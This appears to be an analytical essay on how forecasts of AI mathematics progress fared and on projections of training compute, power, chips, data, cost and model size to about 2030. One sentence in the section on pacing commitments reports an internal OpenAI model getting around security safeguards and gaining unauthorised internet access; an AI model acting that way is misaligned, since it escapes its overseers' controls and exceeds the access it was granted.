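Forecasts of mathematics in a later survey were much more accurate. When the record score on FrontierMath was 2%, participants predicted the best score at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The model raised the record to 24%, which in log-odds is more than three-quarters of the rise from 2% to 40.7%. Anyone who answered after the announcement had to predict only the rest of the rise.

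The histories of o3 and GPT-5 suggest that a twentyfold rise in the score in about a year was foreseeable and possible without a larger pretraining run at the leading company. The survey's benchmark questions did not cover training compute, so there is no forecast of scale to compare with that rise.

In 2026, AI's general ability stayed close to an earlier forecast, while its performance in research-level mathematics exceeded it. The forecast, made when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 154, predicted a top score of 169 for 2026, about one more year of growth on trend. GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September. The forecast also predicted a best score of 80–85% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, and Astra scored 97.6% on the much harder Tier 4. Better models don't explain all of that difference, because Epoch AI removed faulty problems in June, which made the benchmark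 more solvable.

Extrapolation is the obvious way to forecast training compute in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute found that a simple algorithm continuing current trends beat the tournament's individual participants, and even their combined forecasts didn't clearly beat it. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, it will reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. No known run is close to that.

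The year 2026 appears to be the clearest case of AI mathematics advancing sooner than forecast without a larger increase in scale than forecast. But the data on compute are worst for that year, and one of the internal models that proved the famous conjectures could have matched the trend in compute without outsiders knowing.

### What an early result can show about scale

Even if perfect data showed that Christiano forecast the size of training runs correctly but progress in AI mathematics wrongly, scale could still have been important. He may have misjudged only how much that compute would improve mathematical ability. This is a natural mistake when scores start near zero, because success on long problems can rise abruptly.

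Google tested PaLM both with the extra mathematical training that produced Minerva and without it, so the larger model's own contribution can be measured separately. No such test exists for the olympiad models or the 2026 models.

New benchmarks also tend to produce early surprises. A reader of Steinhardt's review gave the example of LAMBADA, a language test whose best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of release. Researchers had tried few methods on MATH by August 2021, so forecasters had little basis for judging how far better methods would raise scores. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions, which may have made them look more confident than they were.

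The compute forecasts are hard to score because the result depends on the assumed price of compute and on models that haven't been released. For the same spending, Cotra's forecast for 2025 looks nearly perfect at her 2020 price and almost eight times too high at her 2022 price. She also guessed that the largest unreleased models might cost two to eight times as much as public ones. If so, a forecast that seems too high could have been too low.

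The olympiad bet and the 2022 tournament also concern the same gold medal, so they aren't independent evidence. The tournament asked about mathematics and spending separately, so its medians can't show how much participants thought one depended on the other. Forecasters could address the link directly by giving two probabilities for a mathematical milestone, one if the largest training run stays below a stated size and one if it exceeds that size. A forecaster who thinks scale is essential would give two very different probabilities.

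## Projections of compute, cost and model size to about 2030

Forecasters mostly project scale to 2030 by extending the past growth of training runs, then checking whether there will be enough power, chips, data and money to sustain it. These projections are a better guide to the largest run a developer could carry out than to the one it will choose.

### How the main projections work

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of several limits would allow by 2030. It assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can get 10–40% of the available chips and data centre power.

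| Limit | Assumption for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Hardware and training methods of 2024 | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

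Latency limits training runs because a model must finish one batch of text before it starts the next, and signals take time to pass through its layers and between chips. Beyond a certain point, adding chips no longer shortens the run.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electric power would be the first limit reached. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, and is also the level training compute would reach by then if it grew fourfold a year. The run would happen only if someone were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

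Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. It treats compute as the main driver of progress, and argues that the most important new methods are those that let developers use more of it. It cited proving a substantive new theorem without human help as an example of a task on which scaling had not yet brought much improvement. AI systems did this within about a year, although no known training run had used more compute than Grok 4's. The compute projection could therefore turn out right even though compute was a poor guide to progress in mathematics.

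Two other projections estimate how many models will exceed a given compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the largest training run of each year from investment, chip prices and run length. It then assumes that other models are distributed below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010, and counts how many exceed the threshold. In the median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year.

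| Scenario for 2030 | Hardware for the largest run | Models within a factor of ten of the largest run | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 |

Epoch AI originally assumed more investment in the median and aggressive scenarios. It lowered the figures after finding that all the projected runs together would need an unreasonable amount of power.

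Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 81 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. They assumed that the total compute available for AI would grow 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with the lower given three times the weight. They also assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the largest run taking between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute.

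If either projection is right, most leading models of 2028 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, so a breakthrough in mathematics will probably come from a model above that level whether or not compute caused it. A threshold set relative to the largest training run stays informative for longer, because Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of that run. Both counts depend on outsiders' estimates of training compute, which Anthropic's disclosure showed can be too high.

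### Nesov's model sizes to 2031

Vladimir Nesov has projected parameter counts as well as compute. He estimates how much power a leading company will devote to pretraining, converts that power into operations over three months at 40% utilisation, and works out the best model size for that budget. He assumes developers will have 200 trillion tokens of distinct training data, and that from 2028 their models will activate one parameter in thirty.

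For 2028, he expects three gigawatts of pretraining hardware, which gives 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A model that activates one parameter in thirty should, by his estimate, train on 240 tokens per active parameter, so

C = 6 × N × 240N = 1,440N²

and N is about 3.7 trillion active parameters. That model would need 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times as many as exist. Nesov splits the shortfall evenly, making the model 2.1 times larger and using each token 2.1 times. The result has 7.9 trillion active parameters and about 240 trillion in total.

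| Year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Total with a quarter of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 12 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 84 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2030 | 10²⁹ | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 280 trillion |
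| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 500 trillion |

Nesov's compute figures are probably too high. After Anthropic's disclosure, he wrote in his reply to backslashN that he now expects about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model of 2027, a quarter of his earlier figure. He lowered it partly because he now assumes 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic. The last column of the table divides his earlier figure for each year by four and keeps his other assumptions.

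Even with that cut, total parameters grow more than fiftyfold between 2026 and 2030. Active parameters grow only about 14-fold, and the rest of the growth in total parameters comes from activating a smaller share of the model. This shift to sparser models depends on servers with enough memory. Nesov calculates that the racks in wide use in 2027 could serve models with at most about 83 trillion parameters at a reasonable speed, and those of 2028 about 440 trillion. He therefore expects pretraining compute, rather than server memory, to limit model size from 2028.

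### Extending recent growth by four years

While frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold, Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over the four years from late 2026 to late 2030, these rates compound as follows:

- training compute at its past rate: 5⁴ = 625
- training compute at the rate of chip sales: 2.5⁴ ≈ 39
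- cost at its past rate: 3.5⁴ ≈ 150

The projections depend as much on the starting run as on the growth rate, so the table uses four possible starting runs. Costs assume, as earlier, a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and utilisation of 15–35%.

| Starting run in late 2026 | Start (FLOP) | Late 2030 at 2.5-fold a year | Late 2030 at fivefold a year | Cost in late 2030 at 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
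| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | $24–56 billion |
| Nesov's assumption for Claude Fable 5 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.9 × 10²⁹ | $70–170 billion |
| Grok 4, the largest known run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁸ | 3.1 × 10²⁹ | $120–280 billion |
| Where the trend would have put the largest run | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 3.1 × 10³⁰ | $1.2–2.8 trillion |

Fivefold growth from the last starting point is implausible because it leads to 3.1 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is more than Epoch AI's highest estimate of what US power supplies would allow. A single run would also cost more than the world now spends on AI infrastructure in a year. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 ends at the top of the range for a single site, so it is possible only if nearly everything goes well. The results for 2.5-fold growth from the first three starting points are within all of Epoch AI's limits.

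If parameters keep growing as the square root of compute, a 625-fold increase in compute would make models 25 times as large, so a model with 5 trillion total parameters would grow to 125 trillion. A 39-fold increase would make models about six times as large, and the same model would grow to about 31 trillion.

The growth rate also affects how often a jump will coincide with a tenfold larger run. Compute grows tenfold in 17 months if it increases fivefold a year, and in 30 months if it increases 2.5-fold a year. At the slower rate, if generations are a year and a half apart, each would use only about four times the compute of the last. A tenfold increase between generations would then be unusual, so a jump that came with one would be stronger evidence that scale mattered.

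### Power and chips

Epoch AI's estimate of power demand starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected the power needed to fall fourfold by 2030 because of more efficient chips, a further twofold because of 8-bit arithmetic, and a further threefold because of longer runs. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. In a later white paper with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4–16 gigawatts.

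A similar check works for the extrapolation from Grok 4. At 35% utilisation, a run of 3.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP that lasts almost nine months needs about 40 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's data centres used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. If energy efficiency improves 1.28-fold a year, as it did from 2010 to 2024, the run would draw about 13 gigawatts, which is within the white paper's range. Completing the same run in 100 days would take 34 gigawatts. The 3.1 × 10³⁰ FLOP in the table's last row would need about 130 gigawatts even over nine months.

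Money alone can't remove the power limit quickly. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, but US transmission lines typically take about ten, and new power plants recently waited five years on average for a grid connection. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so developers would have to start construction by around the end of 2028 to have the sites ready for a training run in late 2030.

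*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. Epoch AI later found that the record for a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. At 35% utilisation, it could perform 2 × 10²⁸ operations in about six months. The hardware for the training run projected by the slower extrapolation from Grok 4 should therefore exist almost three years before the projected date.

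Meeting the faster extrapolation would take about eleven sites of that size. Companies can link distant sites, because each site can process its own share of the data and exchange updates with the others after every batch. Epoch AI expects the fibre connections available by 2030 to support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The supply of AI chips depends mainly on manufacturers' capacity to make memory and to package it with processors. In 2024, Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30–100% a year. Because each generation of chips is also more powerful, total computing power grows faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI sees some sign that growth in new computing power has slowed below 2.5-fold a year, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

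### Data, money and the length of runs

In 2024, the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, with a range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters, and training it would take 6 × (25 × 10¹²) × (500 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond that, developers need images, video, synthetic text or repeated passes over the same data. Mixture-of-experts models reach this limit with less compute because they need more tokens per active parameter.

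Data is a weaker limit for mathematics than for general knowledge, because developers can do more reinforcement learning without finding more human text. But *Slowdown After 2028* warns that such training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has. If so, a shortage of good pretraining data would eventually hold back mathematics too.

The extrapolation from Grok 4 would require a large but not absurd amount of money. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion when it had the computing power of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, 40 million H100-equivalents would cost $2 trillion. If performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, the cost would fall to about $400 billion by late 2030, which is between Epoch AI's median and aggressive scenarios. If a company used the hardware for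 four years, a nine-month training run would account for less than a fifth of that cost, or around $75 billion. The extrapolated cost of $120–280 billion is higher partly because it starts from rental prices, which include the cloud company's profit.

Investors have less room to keep increasing their spending than they had a few years ago. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If the total computing power of chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power every year, spending has to grow 1.68-fold a year. It would reach about $8 trillion a year by late 2030,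 or roughly 8% of today's gross world product. The industry as a whole would therefore struggle to sustain even the slower growth rate unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

Runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Beyond some length, a developer would do better to wait and start later with better chips and methods. If these together improve g-fold a year, a simple model gives the best length of run as

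T = 1 / ln(g) years

Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. Multiplying these rates gives a g of 4.05, which makes T, the limit on the length of a training run, 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's interval for this limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months. It expects runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The best length for a training run gets shorter as methods improve faster. If methods improve sixfold a year, the formula gives a best length of 5.7 months. Developers can partly get around this limit on run length by adding new chips during a run, or by continuing to train an existing model, as OpenAI and Anthropic may already do. If runs stopped getting longer now and nothing else compensated, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the increase over four years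 would be about 160-fold instead of 625-fold.

### Taking a larger share of the world's compute

A company's largest training run can grow faster than the world's supply of chips if the company gets a larger share of that supply or devotes more of its own chips to the run. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20%. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half.

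In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world total. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

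Final training runs use a small share of the world's AI chips. A run of Grok 4's size needs about 170,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at 35% utilisation, about 1% of the 16 million working at the end of 2025. *AI in 2030* gives 2.5% as the usual figure for frontier runs. Epoch AI thought that in 2030 one company might control a third of the power for AI data centres and put 80% of that share, or 26% of the total, into a single run when the run starts. Going from 1–2.5% to 26% would make the largest run 10 to 26 times bigger even if the world's stock of chips did not grow. At fivefold annual growth, the same increase would take between 17 months and two years.

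The world's stock of AI chips would then need to grow only moderately for the largest run to reach 3.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It would have to grow about 1.3-fold a year for a nine-month run, or 1.7-fold a year for a 100-day run. These rates are based on the assumptions that the world will have 50 million working H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier, and that one run could use 26% of the total in late 2030.

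This kind of growth can happen only once. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that after 2027–2029, training compute will grow at only a third to a quarter of its earlier rate. At that pace, it would take 20 to 25 years to match the increase from the roughly six years of scaling after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI also expects a slowdown but doesn't expect progress to stop, since the stock of chips can keep growing for years even if spending is flat.

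### Why final runs may grow more slowly than available compute

A developer would have to concentrate its chips on one run to reach these limits, but in 2026 a run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost only 4–8% of Anthropic's research and development spending for half a year.

Serving customers competes with training for chips. *AI scaling* describes demand for tokens as growing much faster than supply. Suppose a company's compute grows fourfold a year, but the share it gives to final training runs falls from 20% to 10% over two years because serving customers takes a larger share. The compute for its final training runs would then grow only 2.8-fold a year.

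Larger models add to this pressure because they cost more to run. Nesov's 2028 model has six times as many active parameters as his original guess for Mythos 5. He estimates that it might cost $33 per million input tokens, even on more efficient chips, compared with $10 for Mythos 5. Companies may therefore prefer smaller models with longer reasoning for most customers.

Reinforcement learning also leaves less of a final run's compute for pretraining. If each stage gets half the compute, the model should be about 30% smaller than if pretraining used all of it.

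### Pacing commitments

Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow development enough to make it safe (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

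These delays barely change the projections. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's delay at six weeks or more. If compute grows fivefold a year, it rises by only about 20% in six weeks.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could lengthen over time and that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for a future law. The rule slows the discovery of better methods but not training runs. If methods improve sixfold a year, delaying all of that progress by 90 days would reduce efficiency by a factor of about 1.6. Developers might then rely more on scale, since the waiting period doesn't stop them from buying chips or making a run larger.

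A cap on compute would affect final training runs directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited figures on their compute use and limit the share used for making models more capable, including training. In their example, that share starts at 64%, and they estimate that capping it at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster) by about a year. Going from 64% to 15% would cut the compute for this work by a factor of 4.3, which a company whose compute grows fourfold a year would make up in just over a year. They consider a year too short to make AI safe, and want governments to use it to set up a more lasting policy.

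### Staying below 10²⁶ operations or building much larger models

Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier with runs below 10²⁶ operations. That depends partly on how fast methods improve. If they improve sixfold a year for four years, a run of 10²⁶ operations in late 2030 would match a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁹ operations using 2026 methods, a larger gain than most developers could get from hardware alone. If they improve threefold a year, the equivalent would be only about 8 × 10²⁷ operations.

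Kaplan's scenario also depends on the developer's competitors. A rival with equally good methods and a run of 3.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP would have about 3,000 times as much effective compute. If methods become six times as efficient each year, the developer with the smaller run would need methods about four and a half years ahead to make up the difference. The scenario is therefore much more likely if other developers also keep their runs small, or if pretraining brings them little further benefit.

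Some methods also work better in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. A developer that stopped enlarging its runs would miss later gains of this kind. Davidson thinks the effect on AI-driven progress is probably small, because companies likely measure their progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time.

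The case for much larger base models is strongest for obscure facts and for tasks that are both rare and complex, where better reasoning can't easily replace size. Extra inactive parameters also add little to the cost of running a model once servers have enough memory, so Nesov sees little reason for companies to keep their biggest models far smaller than the hardware allows. He estimates that his 2028 model would have about 20 times the effective pretraining compute of his 2026 model. By his comparison, the 2028 model might surpass Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 surpasses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

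The model that Anthropic has delayed until January could be an early test. Nesov guesses that it will be larger than Fable 5 and take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations to train, five times his figure for Fable 5. With the same design and the same number of tokens per parameter, it would be about 2.2 times as large as Fable 5. Both increases would be below the thresholds of tenfold for compute and threefold for size, even if the model brought a fast jump in mathematics.
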